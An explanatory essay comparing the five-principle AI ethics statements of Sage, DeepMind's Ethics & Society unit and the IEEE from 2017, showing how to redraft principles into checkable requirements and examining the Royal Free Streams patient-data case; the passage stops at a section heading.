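# What the five-principle AI ethics frameworks of 2017 commit developers to in practice

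## The three five-principle sets of 2017 and whom they bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) ethics principles are short public statements of what people who build or use AI should value and how they should behave. Companies, professional bodies, campaign groups and governments published dozens in the late 2010s. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compares 27 sets, 13 of them from 2017.

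Three of the 2017 sets had five principles. Sage, a British maker of accounting software, published "The Ethics of Code" on 27 June. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, announced its five principles on 3 October, together with a new research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society. In December the IEEE, an engineers' association with more than 420,000 members, released the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document that opens with five "General Principles".

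Other sets of the time were larger. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, issued the 23 Asilomar AI Principles in January 2017, and the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded body whose members include Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft, issued its tenets in 2016. Later sets of five principles came from the European expert group AI4People in 2018, the US Department of Defense in 2020 and the UK government in 2023.

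Comparing such texts requires four terms, illustrated here with a café. A *principle* is a general statement of what someone should value or do, with no threshold or test, such as "we serve safe food". A *requirement* fixes who must do what, to what standard and by when, so that anyone can see a breach. For example, the duty manager must keep the fridge at 5 °C or below throughout opening hours. A *test* is a procedure, fixed in advance, that shows whether the café meets the requirement, such as an inspector checking the fridge's thermometer log for any reading above 5 °C. The *duty-bearer* is the person, team or company that a principle or requirement binds. The fridge requirement binds the duty manager, but "we serve safe food" doesn't specify whether the cook, the manager or the owner is responsible if the food is unsafe.

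### Sage's "Ethics of Code"

Kriti Sharma, then Sage's vice-president for AI and bots, presented the five principles on stage in Toronto to more than 1,000 customers and business partners. In its press release, *Sage shares core principles for designing AI for business* (2017), the company traced them to its work on Pegg, a chatbot that lets small businesses track expenses through messaging apps. The principles are these:

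1. "AI should reflect the diversity of the users it serves": developers should filter bias out of the data from which a system learns, so that it does not repeat stereotypes.
2. "AI must be held to account – and so must users": people soon come to trust a system, so it should answer for its decisions as a human expert would.
3. "Reward AI for 'showing its workings'": developers should reward a system in training for acting in line with human values, as well as for reaching its goal.
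4. "AI should level the playing field": the industry should build technology that helps people with poor sight, dyslexia or limited mobility.
5. "AI will replace, but it must also create": as machines take over routine tasks, people need training for the new work that follows.

Sage's account of whom these principles address varied with the audience. In the release, the company recommended them to the whole technology community, and Sharma asked "big businesses, small business and hackers alike" to bear them in mind. Sharma (2017), in *Five core principles for developing AI for business*, presented them as personal working values and as guidelines that others should adopt. In an article for a Brazilian software association, Sharma wrote that they would guide all of Sage's activities in AI. That is the clearest commitment by the company itself, but it does not specify which team or manager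 at Sage would carry it out.

The accountability principle has a stranger gap, because its heading makes the AI system and its users answerable but not the company that sells the system. A chatbot cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a customer whom Pegg misled would not learn from this principle where to complain.

Sage announced no consequence for breaching its principles. It credited Pegg, its expenses chatbot, with "100% compliance" with them, but described no procedure or pass mark. It is hard to see how the company could have measured whether an expenses chatbot levels the playing field, so buyers have good reason to treat the figure as advertising.

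### DeepMind's principles for a research unit

Sean Legassick and Verity Harding, who co-led the new unit, announced it in a blog post, *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017). They gave it two aims: helping the people who build AI to act ethically in their daily work, and helping society to foresee and steer the technology's effects. The unit would do its own research and pay for research by others. It began with six staff and planned to grow to 25 the following year, according to Science Trends' *Google's DeepMind launches AI ethics research unit*. Science Trends also noted that the launch followed a ruling against a London hospital for passing patient data to DeepMind.

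Six outside Fellows advised the unit: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate leader Christiana Figueres and James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey. Legassick and Harding wrote that DeepMind had developed the principles with these Fellows, other academics and civil society. TechSmart (2017), a South African technology magazine, printed their wording, which comes to this:

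1. Social benefit: developers should make AI serve the social and environmental good worldwide and help to build fairer, more equal societies.
2. Rigorous and evidence-based: the unit will hold its studies of AI's social effects to the academic standards of DeepMind's technical research.
3. Transparent and open: the unit will disclose whom it works with and what it funds, attach no restrictions to its grants, and never try to influence the results of studies it commissions.
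4. Diverse and interdisciplinary: the unit will bring as many viewpoints and disciplines as it can into its work.
5. Collaborative and inclusive: all of society should shape a technology that could affect all of society, and should be able to hold it to account.

Only "social benefit" and "collaborative and inclusive" are about AI itself. The other three concern how a research group treats evidence, money and colleagues. Even "collaborative and inclusive", in Science Trends' paraphrase, commits the group in practice to supporting academic and public discussion. Legassick and Harding said openly that the principles were meant to guarantee "the rigor, transparency and social accountability of our work".

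DeepMind's principles were to guide the work of its Ethics & Society unit, as Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* correctly reported. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* wrongly described them as guiding "future AI research" in general. The difference matters because, according to The Verge's launch report (2017), the unit's researchers would work in parallel to DeepMind's product staff and have no hand in making the products. A DeepMind engineer outside the unit who released a system in 2018 whose outputs nobody could explain would not have broken the "transparent and open" principle, but a member of the unit who concealed a funded project would have.

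For the same reason, "transparent and open" comes closer to a requirement than anything else in the three sets. It binds the unit, and the words "always", "all" and "never" set a standard that a single restrictive clause in a grant contract would breach. But Legassick and Harding named nobody to inspect the contracts and attached no consequence to a breach of this or any other principle. They asked for feedback, and the Fellows' brief included "oversight", but only of the unit's research strategy and work programme.

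The phrase "meaningful human control" appears in DeepMind's launch post before the five principles, though people often attribute it to the principles themselves. Legassick and Harding state there, as DeepMind's starting premise, that "all AI applications should remain under meaningful human control" and should serve socially beneficial purposes. The phrase was already familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. The premise is much broader than the principles, since it covers every application of AI, whoever builds it, but it is weaker as a commitment. It doesn't specify who is responsible for meeting it, and in the next sentence Legassick and Harding add that working out what it means in practice will take scientific inquiry. DeepMind is therefore stating a broad belief about human control, without promising anything about a particular product.

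DeepMind later had separate, company-wide Operating Principles. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) relates them to a decision about an actual system, the protein-structure program AlphaFold. For DeepMind's later releases, the Operating Principles are the text to consult, not the unit's five principles. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory, lists the unit as a project "put to rest" (*DeepMind Ethics & Society group*, 2022).

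### IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 2

More than 250 volunteers from universities, industry, civil society and government wrote the IEEE document. Raja Chatila chaired the initiative as a whole, and Alan Winfield and Mark Halverson chaired its committee on general principles. The authors preferred the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" to "AI". IEEE's *Executive Summary* gives the five principles in a line each:

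1. Human rights: these systems should not infringe internationally recognised human rights.
2. Well-being: designers and users should give priority to measures of human well-being.
3. Accountability: the designers and operators of a system should be responsible and accountable for it.
4. Transparency: systems should operate in a way that people can see into.
5. Awareness of misuse: everyone involved should keep the risk of misuse as low as possible.

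The intended audience is anyone involved in the research, design, manufacture or "messaging" around such systems, including universities, governments and corporations. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019), a sourcebook of such texts, reproduces the detailed recommendations, which spread the duties further. Under accountability, the first recommendation is for legislatures and courts to clarify who is liable. Under misuse, the main remedy is to educate the public, lawmakers and enforcement agencies. Developers therefore have to pick out their own duties from recommendations meant for lawmakers.

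Nobody can formally breach the document. It states that it is not a code of conduct, not an official IEEE position and "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It calls its proposals "candidate recommendations" and lets organisations adopt whichever parts they choose. Version 2 was a draft, open for public comment until March 2018, according to Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers*. One of the earliest replies in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* came from Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, who listed banking, car making and tobacco among the failures of self-regulation and asked IEEE to recommend "non-biased third party checks".

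Still, IEEE went further than Sage or DeepMind towards making its principles testable. For transparency, it recommends new standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency", against which an assessor could judge a system. For accountability, it proposes a register so that people can always find out who is legally responsible for a system. Manufacturers, operators or owners would enter details such as the system's training data and the goal it optimises. IEEE had also opened eleven working groups to draft formal standards, the P7000 series, including one on transparency and one on algorithmic bias. The principles themselves bind nobody, but a purchaser could write a finished standard into a contract.

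The IEEE later expanded its set of five principles. Tech Monitor reported eight general principles in the first full edition, which followed version 2. NorwAI's *IEEE standards on AI* lists them, and the additions are data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness and competence. A contract or policy that cites "the IEEE principles" therefore needs to name the version.

### Shared words, different duties

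The three sets share much of their vocabulary, which makes them look more alike than they are.

| Matter | Sage | DeepMind's unit | IEEE, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social benefit | Access for disabled people; training for new work | The social and environmental good worldwide | Priority for measures of well-being |
| Transparency | "Showing its workings", explained as rewards in training | Openness about partners, projects and grants | Systems that people can see into |
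| Diversity and inclusion | Less bias in the data, for the sake of users | Many voices and disciplines in the research | No principle of its own |
| Accountability | The AI system and its users | AI accountable to all of society | Designers and operators |
| Human control | No mention | A premise in the launch post, outside the five | Part of human rights; "meaningful" only for weapons |

Transparency is the word most likely to mislead. Zeng and colleagues observed that some authors want a transparent system so they can check its decisions for fairness, while others want one they can trace and control for safety, and that most sets take one side or mix the two. The Asilomar principles are an exception, since they separate "failure transparency", the ability to find out why a system caused harm, from "judicial transparency", a satisfactory explanation when a system takes part in a court's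 decision. DeepMind uses the word for the openness of a funder, which fits neither sense. The text under Sage's heading deals with training and never requires a system to explain itself to a user, although the heading suggests that it would.

Keyword matching does not capture such differences. Zeng and colleagues marked a topic as covered if any of its keywords, or a close relative of one, appeared anywhere in a set, so a promise to publish a list of grants can count as coverage of transparency just as a demand for inspectable systems does. Their method is a poor guide to what anyone undertook to do, but a fair guide to what organisations chose to mention. They found, for instance, that companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, which fits the Sage and DeepMind sets, neither of which gave privacy its own principle.

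Sage and DeepMind also mean different things by "diversity". Sage's principle concerns the people who use a product and the data behind it, while DeepMind's concerns who takes part in the research. A company could study voice assistants with economists, lawyers and philosophers from every continent and still sell one that fails to understand many of its customers.

Clarke concluded that the documents in the sourcebook, including IEEE's, "impose no actual obligations on any organisation" and that nobody can enforce them. The sourcebook leaves out Sage's and DeepMind's sets. Clarke's conclusion fits Sage's principles well enough, but it is slightly too harsh on DeepMind's grant promises. It was clear who had to keep those promises, and an outsider with access to the contracts could have checked whether they were met.

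## How to turn a principle into a requirement that can be failed

DeepMind's promises about grants were easier to check than the rest of the 2017 principles because they already contained some of the parts that a working requirement needs. There are seven parts, and a drafter can settle them in this order:

1. Duty-bearer: who must act.
2. Object: the system, contract or document that the duty covers.
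3. Action: what the duty-bearer must do, or must not do.
4. Threshold: the number, level or date that separates success from failure.
5. Evidence: the record that shows which side of the threshold the duty-bearer is on.
6. Judge: the person who reads the evidence and decides, preferably someone other than the duty-bearer.
7. Consequence: what happens after a failure.

In the café, the requirement has four parts: the duty manager, the fridge, keeping it cold, and the 5 °C limit. The test has two parts, the thermometer log as evidence and the inspector as judge. The consequence, perhaps a fine, belongs to neither, but a company that loses nothing by failing has little reason to run the test.

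### DeepMind's funding promise, rewritten

In TechSmart's copy of the principles, the Ethics & Society unit promises to "always be open about who we work with and what projects we fund". That supplies a duty-bearer (the unit) and an object (its partners and projects). It doesn't supply an action, because a unit could call itself open if it published a full list or if it merely answered when a journalist asked. A drafter might write this instead:

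> From 1 January 2018, the unit's two co-leads enter every grant, research commission and partnership agreement in a public register within 30 days of signing it. Each entry lists the other party, the amount, the purpose and the date. Every February, an outside auditor compares the register with the unit's contracts and payments for the previous year and publishes the result. One missing or late entry is a breach. After a breach, the unit signs no new agreements until the co-leads have corrected the register and published an explanation.

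Someone who reads only the register can't see that a grant is missing from it. The auditor therefore has to look for an entry matching each payment and contract, so the unit must give the auditor access to both.

Zero missing entries is a sensible threshold here because the unit knows about every agreement it signs and can write an entry in minutes. Zero errors would be an unreasonable threshold for a speech-recognition program, which will always get some words wrong.

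The drafter gives up part of the promise so that the rest can be checked. "Who we work with" could include an academic who advises the unit informally over lunch, but the register leaves that person out because there is no signed agreement for an auditor to find. Exceptions, such as one for a grantee whom publicity would endanger, also have to be in the text from the start. Otherwise the unit can invent one after the auditor finds a gap.

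An auditor can check the unit's promise of unrestricted grants by reading the contracts. Its promise not to influence commissioned studies is harder to check, because staff could influence a study by phone and leave no record. The unit could give researchers a contractual right to publish without its approval, and have its staff log every comment they make on a draft. An auditor would then catch a veto, but could easily miss a hint about future funding.

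### Sorting the other four principles

DeepMind's sentence on social benefit gives a drafter much less to work with, because it makes the global good an aim without specifying who must pursue it. If DeepMind released a system that put thousands of clerks out of work, defenders could point to lower prices and critics to lost wages. The sentence provides no way to decide between them.

A principle that AI should serve the global good yields a test only when someone adds a measure and a threshold. For example, a company could require the team behind a program that controls data-centre cooling to cut electricity use per server by 10% within a year. An engineer could then tell from the meter readings whether the team had failed. But this tests only one benefit of one system, and someone would still have to argue that this benefit amounts to a global good.

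The verbs in DeepMind's text are a quick guide to how much redrafting each principle needs. The table runs from the least redrafting to the most, and its last column gives invented examples of what could then count as a breach.

| Principle | DeepMind's verb | What the drafter must add | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent and open | "We will always" | A register, a deadline and an auditor | One unlisted grant |
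| Rigorous and evidence-based | "we're committed to" | A review procedure for every study | A study published without two outside reviews |
| Diverse and interdisciplinary | "We will strive" | A minimum range of disciplines for each project | A project staffed only by computer scientists |
| Collaborative and inclusive | "We believe" | A duty-bearer, and a way for the public to object | A research programme adopted without a reply to public comments |
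| Social benefit | "We believe" | A duty-bearer, a system, a measure and a threshold | A system that misses its target |

"Rigorous and evidence-based" is fairly easy to convert because it refers to academic standards, and universities already have procedures, such as peer review, that the unit could borrow. "Strive" is harder because a unit that invites ten sociologists and gets no replies has still striven. A drafter must either delete the word or write the requirement about invitations. "Collaborative and inclusive" requires a whole technology to be accountable to all of society, which is far more than a small research unit could deliver, so the breach in the table covers only the unit's own programme.

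### Four published methods

Several people and organisations have published methods for turning principles into requirements. Four are detailed enough to compare, and each moves in stages from a general word to something a team can do or measure.

Van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, proposed the *values hierarchy*, whose three levels are values, norms and design requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* applies it to autonomy. One norm is to avoid steering users' decisions, and one design requirement is that the system always shows users the options open to them. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, suggests also working up the hierarchy, starting from an existing design requirement and asking what it is for, which can reveal values that nobody had written down.

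*From Principles to Practice* (2020), by the AI Ethics Impact Group, sets out an *indicator model* with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. Criteria define when a system fulfils a value. For transparency, one criterion is disclosure of where the data came from. Each criterion has indicators, phrased as questions, such as "Is the data's origin documented?" Each indicator has a scale of possible answers, called observables. For the origin of data, they range from comprehensive logging of all training and operating data to no logging.

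*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how to apply IEEE 7000, a standard that grew out of the P7000 series. A team asks the people whom a system will affect what they value, and turns the answers into "ethical value requirements". For each requirement, the team lists the threats that could stop the system from meeting it and designs a control against each threat. A numbered Value Register records these steps, so that a reviewer can trace a button on a screen back to the value behind it. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group that wrote the standard and Winkler was a member, so they know it well but are not neutral about its merits.

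Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal rulebook for product teams. Version 2, which the company released to the public (Microsoft, 2022), divides Microsoft's six AI principles into 17 goals and most of those goals into numbered requirements. For example, the launch post explains that the accountability principle becomes goals on impact assessment, data governance and human oversight, among others (Microsoft, 2022).

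### Choosing a meaning

No method can deduce requirements from a value by logic alone. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with a lake. Everyone may agree that the water should be of good quality, but people who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, while the fish population does better with more, so whoever sets a phosphate limit has to choose which of them to favour.

Privacy in a health app shows the same thing in software. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy:

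- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can and delete it after a time.
- If privacy means control, the app needs screens on which users decide who sees what, and a database that keeps track of their decisions.
- If privacy means that information stays in its proper context, the app must let data flow to a patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer.

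An app could pass a test written for one meaning and fail tests written for the other two. The requirement therefore has to state which meaning its drafter chose, or the company can switch to another when a result looks bad.

IEEE 7000 raises the related question of whose values to start from. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an exercise in which students in Vienna analysed an indoor location-tracking system for older customers of a fashion shop. Students who had first read a list of ethical principles identified privacy as the main issue. Students who had instead visited the shop and talked to customers found that customers cared most about getting help quickly and would share their location in return. The groups differed in both what they had read and whom they had met, so the exercise can't isolate the effect of the list. But it shows how a drafter who starts from five published principles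 could overlook what users want most.

However, a team using the standard can't ignore its organisation's published principles. When managers and stakeholders rank the values they have collected, their criteria include respect for any ethical principles the organisation has stated, existing ethical guidelines, and harm to society. Sage could not have applied IEEE 7000 properly without considering its "Ethics of Code" in the ranking. In the shop, legal and political expectations could move privacy back above helpfulness, or at least high enough for the system to comply with the law.

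Clarke (2019), in *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI*, prefers to start with risk assessment rather than ethical analysis, because philosophers' norms rarely come close to operational guidance. Clarke would have a company assess the risks separately from the standpoint of each affected group. This includes "usees", people whom a system affects although they never use it, such as those with a file at a credit bureau. Separate assessments help set a requirement's object and threshold by showing which harms matter to whom, but somebody still has to make the ethical choice of which group's risks count most.

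### Choosing a threshold

The indicator model produces grades but sets no pass mark. HLRS, the high-performance computing centre in Stuttgart, describes a scale from A to G for each value, to be shown on a label like the energy label on household appliances. The AI Ethics Impact Group deliberately left regulators and users to decide what is acceptable. To help them, it sorts the uses of AI into five classes, according to how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on its decision. Class 0 needs no ethical assessment, and in class 4 nobody should use an automated decision system at all. A regulator could then demand, for example, at least a C for transparency in class 2. Until someone sets such a minimum, even a G does not count as a failure.

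Under IEEE 7000, a requirement should be more precise than a principle but doesn't have to include numbers. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a requirement that users can consent to data processing in an "easy and informed way", with information that is instantly accessible and comprehensible to laypeople. They recommend qualifying each requirement with adjectives like these, or even with quantified thresholds. Adjectives alone are not enough for a test, but "comprehensible for laypeople" becomes testable if, for instance, at least 18 of 20 people without technical training must be able to explain after one reading what the company will do with their data.

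Version 2 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard usually requires teams to set their own thresholds. Under its goal on quality of service, a team must document any minimum level of performance for all groups of users and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Microsoft specifies neither figure. That is reasonable for a rulebook that covers everything from translation to medical software, but it lets a team choose a target it expects to meet. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the team wrote down the target before it saw the results.

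Some of Microsoft's most easily checked requirements concern procedure. A team must complete an impact assessment and get the necessary approvals before development starts, and must update the assessment at least once a year, so anyone with the dates can spot a breach. But the AI Ethics Impact Group warns that rules about process alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. A team could file every assessment on time and still release a harmful product, so a company also needs requirements for the system itself.

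### Choosing a judge and a consequence

Microsoft specifies who judges its AI systems, and the judges are its own employees. Each impact assessment lists reviewers, and the company's Office of Responsible AI joins them for "Sensitive Uses", systems that could do significant harm. If a system misses a release criterion for human oversight, for instance, the team and its reviewers must write a plan for how the gap "will be managed until it can be closed". That requirement doesn't expressly forbid release in the meantime. A team can therefore fail the criterion and still comply with the Standard, as long as it documents a plan.

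The consequences are firmer when evidence refutes the claim that a system is fit for an intended use. The team must then fix the problem, discontinue the system, or remove that use from its customer materials and warn existing customers. It must also correct the published documentation, which gives customers some chance to see that something went wrong.

IEEE 7000 largely leaves the organisation that applies it to decide who judges whether a requirement has been met. Spiekermann and Winkler suggest that certifiers could use the thresholds in a Value Register, but the preface to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international edition of the standard, calls use of the standard "wholly voluntary". When a value doesn't materialise as planned, the team can start another round of analysis and redesign, which is useful engineering but does nothing for a user the system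 has harmed.

The table sets the four methods side by side on these points.

| Method | Who sets the threshold | Who judges | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values hierarchy | Designers, with stakeholders | Not specified | Usually redesign |
| Indicator model | Regulators or users | Regulators or users | A lower grade, or exclusion where a minimum applies |
| IEEE 7000 | The project team | The organisation, or a certifier | New analysis and redesign |
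| Microsoft's Standard, version 2 | Mostly the product team | Internal reviewers | A documented plan; sometimes withdrawal of a use |

None of the four methods would have supplied the outside auditor or the freeze on new agreements in the redrafted DeepMind promise. A company that adopts one still has to add those parts itself, or a customer or regulator has to insist on them.

### Which versions are current

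Microsoft replaced version 2 of its Standard during the year to mid-2026. It had written the first version in 2019 and the second in 2022, then added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on autonomous agents and other new capabilities in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), published at the start of September according to *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026), describes the new Standard. The Standard now has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, and scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

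The separate chapters should make it easier to tell who must meet each requirement. They also mean that anyone citing a numbered requirement from version 2 against a product Microsoft releases now should first check that requirement against the new text.

Microsoft is also the clearest example of a method in daily use. From July 2025 to June 2026, it did more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. These counts measure activity, and outsiders can't tell from them how often a team missed a criterion. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) adds that several products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, are certified against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An outside assessor judges the management system for this certification, but that is different from checking whether each product met its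 targets.

IEEE 7000 is still in its first edition, from September 2021. The IEEE catalogue (2021) lists it as active, with no revision under way, and the international edition of November 2022 is numbered 24748-7000. An active listing doesn't show that companies follow the standard. The trials that Spiekermann and Winkler report include one at a telemedicine start-up in Vienna and one at Yoma, a UNICEF platform. Yoma's chief technology officer said the method changed "80–85%" of how one designs a system and that he would use it again.

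The indicator model is mainly a research tool, and its developers revised it in 2022. In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand added a level for principles between values and criteria, since values describe what is good and principles describe how to act. They tried the extended model on a robot that scouts for radiological hazards and on a face-swapping program, and expected each new use to need its own indicators. Van de Poel's hierarchy has no official edition or certification, but his 2024 chapter still presents the three levels from 2013 as a working tool.

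### Why principles worked better in medicine

Many sets of AI principles resemble the principles of medical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices. Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that medicine has four supports that AI development lacks:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a special duty of loyalty.
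- The profession has a long history, from which it has built up detailed norms of good practice.
- Medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice.
- Legal and professional bodies can hold doctors to account.

A surgeon who operates without consent can lose the right to practise, but most software engineers don't have a licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt, quoted by Spiekermann and Winkler, complains that the hard part, translating values into good practice, "is kicked down the road like the proverbial can".

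They reply that IEEE 7000 supplies the missing method. That answers only one of Mittelstadt's four points, and only in part, because a handful of case studies by people close to the standard doesn't make it a proven method. In three of these studies, they report, teams found ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development does, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the harms were prevented.

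A requirement that is judged by an outsider and carries a real consequence for failure can also give developers some of the accountability that doctors face. For instance, a hospital could refuse to pay a software supplier that exceeds an agreed error rate, whatever the supplier's engineers think of medical ethics.

The lack of a shared aim is harder to fix. Clarke points out that company directors must act in the company's best interests, so they can attend to wider ethical questions only where there is a business case. If a requirement conflicts with the company's profits, its managers have a duty to the company and often no comparably strong duty to the user. Mittelstadt's objection is therefore strong against bare principles and against requirements that a company judges for itself, but weaker against requirements that an outsider can enforce.

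### When requirements conflict

Jess Whittlestone and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, object that principles conflict in practice and that a list of principles gives no guidance on resolving those conflicts. For example, a hospital may need more patient data to make a diagnostic tool accurate, but less to keep its promise of privacy. They recommend that people working on AI ethics focus on these tensions and state them openly.

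Translation into requirements makes these conflicts visible sooner. "Safe and sustainable" sounds harmless as a description of a car. Van de Poel notes that a lighter car uses less energy but has less room in its weight budget for airbags and anti-lock brakes, so engineers who have a weight limit and a list of safety features will soon discover whether they can satisfy both. He describes four ways out:

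- Optimise, by putting the values on a common scale and looking for the best total.
- Set a minimum for each value and accept any design that clears them all.
- Respecify a value, choosing another defensible meaning that removes the clash.
- Innovate, by finding a design that avoids the conflict.

The Oosterschelde barrier in the Netherlands is an example of innovation. According to Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, the original plan was to dam the sea inlet, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After protests from fishermen and environmental groups, engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather.

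Setting a minimum for each value fits failable requirements best, because a good score on one value can't hide a failure on another. With optimising, low cost and high accuracy could make up for poor privacy. Sometimes no design meets every minimum, and IEEE 7000 then relies on a ranking of values that managers and stakeholders have agreed in advance. In version 2's fairness rules, Microsoft admits that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and sends teams to their lawyers.

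Neither answer guarantees a fair result. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised people or future generations. But this isn't a reason to avoid writing requirements, because a company that keeps its principles vague faces the same conflicts and settles them without telling anyone.

### When the measure replaces the value

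People may also pursue the measure and forget the value behind it. Economists call a version of this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the cooling requirement above, a team could cut electricity use per server by 10%, and the company could respond to the lower bills by doubling the number of servers. Van de Poel describes this as a rebound effect, in which a more efficient product is cheaper to run, so people use it more and cancel out the saving.

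A measure can also be too narrow without anybody gaming it. Designers had tended to think of privacy as control over information. When Google released Google Glass, which had a built-in camera, people felt that the device intruded on them even when it wasn't recording. The glasses could have scored perfectly on a test of how they handled data, because that test wouldn't have measured what people objected to.

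The AI Ethics Impact Group's indicator model treats indicators as necessary conditions, so a system that fails one has fallen short of the value, but a system that passes them all may still fall short in a way nobody thought to measure. On this reading, a test can support the claim that a company broke its promise much better than the claim that a system is ethical. Microsoft's version 2 addresses the problem earlier, by requiring teams to document how well each model's inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for. A team that uses past arrests to represent crime, for instance, would have to explain the difference before release.

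Drafters can also look for the easiest way to pass a test while defeating its purpose, and then rule it out. In the DeepMind example, the unit could keep a perfect register by asking its parent company, Google, to pay for any project it preferred not to list. The drafter should therefore extend the requirement to grants that anyone else makes at the unit's request, and give the auditor the right to ask Google about them.

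## Checking a claim that a system does good

DeepMind's "social benefit" principle was the hardest of its five to redraft as a requirement. It is easier to handle alongside DeepMind's "rigorous and evidence-based" principle and the IEEE's principles of well-being and awareness of misuse. All four apply to the same task of answering five questions about a system before release and checking the answers afterwards. The last column gives invented answers for a hospital app that warns doctors about kidney damage.

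| Question | Principle behind it | A checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| What good will the system do, and for whom? | Social benefit | More patients leave hospital with working kidneys |
| Compared with what? | Rigorous evidence | The same hospital earlier, and a similar one without the app |
| Measured how? | Well-being | The share of patients whose blood tests are near normal at discharge |
| What harm could it do, including through misuse? | Awareness of misuse | Staff ignore frequent alerts; the supplier uses records for other products |
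| Who judges the answers? | Rigorous evidence | Researchers and a regulator whom the supplier doesn't appoint |

The IEEE principles partly help with the third and fourth questions. A developer who gives priority to well-being can't offer download figures as proof of benefit, but still has to choose a measure. Awareness of misuse is a reason to list possible misuses, but someone still has to identify them.

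DeepMind's Streams app, used at the Royal Free Hospital in London, is a good test case for these questions because a regulator, a review panel, researchers and judges all examined it. The project began in 2015, before any of the three sets of principles existed, and the Ethics and Society unit's principles never covered DeepMind's health business, so nobody at Streams could have broken them. But DeepMind did claim that Streams did good, listing new Streams contracts as examples of "practical social benefit" in its review of the year, *2017* (2017).

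### The patient data agreement

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It has few early symptoms, so doctors usually detect it from a rise in blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. Streams, which used no AI, applied a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula to blood results and sent alerts to specialists' phones.

In a background note on the app, Royal Free London, the NHS trust that runs the hospital, cited an estimate that up to 40,000 people a year die preventably in UK hospitals "from conditions like acute kidney injury". By 2018, the trust was attributing 40,000 deaths to acute kidney injury itself. Even the more careful version is an estimate of the size of the problem, not of how many deaths the app would prevent.

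The Trust signed an agreement with Google UK on 30 September 2015, according to Inside Privacy, and within two months had sent DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. The records covered everyone who had attended the Trust's hospitals, or had a blood test processed in its laboratories, in the previous five years. A live feed then ran until September 2017. The contract also entitled Google and DeepMind to use the data for purposes beyond direct patient care, including improving their commercial prospects, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024).

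The Trust had treated the transfer as part of patient care, but Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, disagreed. ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS* quotes her view that the purpose was to test the app. This matters because NHS staff can normally assume that patients agree to share records for their own treatment, but not for testing a product. In an earlier letter to the Trust, Caldicott (2016) had accepted that such apps could benefit patients, but warned that patients would not get the full benefit without transparency.

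In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the Trust had broken the Data Protection Act. Patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their records, Denham said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). Her office (the ICO) could fine an organisation up to £500,000, but in this case it asked the Trust to sign an undertaking to do four things:

- establish a legal basis for the project and any future trials;
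- set out how it would keep patients' confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment;
- commission an audit and share the results with the Commissioner.

A principle of "social benefit" would not have settled this dispute, since the Trust could point to sick patients and its critics to public trust in the NHS. The legal questions were narrower and could be answered. In its advice to other trusts, the ICO wrote that it was not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records, or that disclosing so many was proportionate. This judgment compares the test with a less intrusive one, which DeepMind later showed was possible by building simulated hospital records. The principle of awareness of misuse would at least have raised the right question in 2015, which was what else Google could do with the records, but the IEEE text did not require anyone to answer it.

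The ruling was against the Trust, which controlled the data. DeepMind was a "data processor", meaning that it handled the data on the Trust's instructions. Even so, DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and had not thought enough about its accountability to patients: "We got that wrong and we need to do better." The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit in 2018 and found that the Trust's use of Streams at the time was lawful but needed some improvements. In July 2019 the Commissioner's office told the Trust that it had no outstanding concerns.

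### DeepMind's independent reviewers

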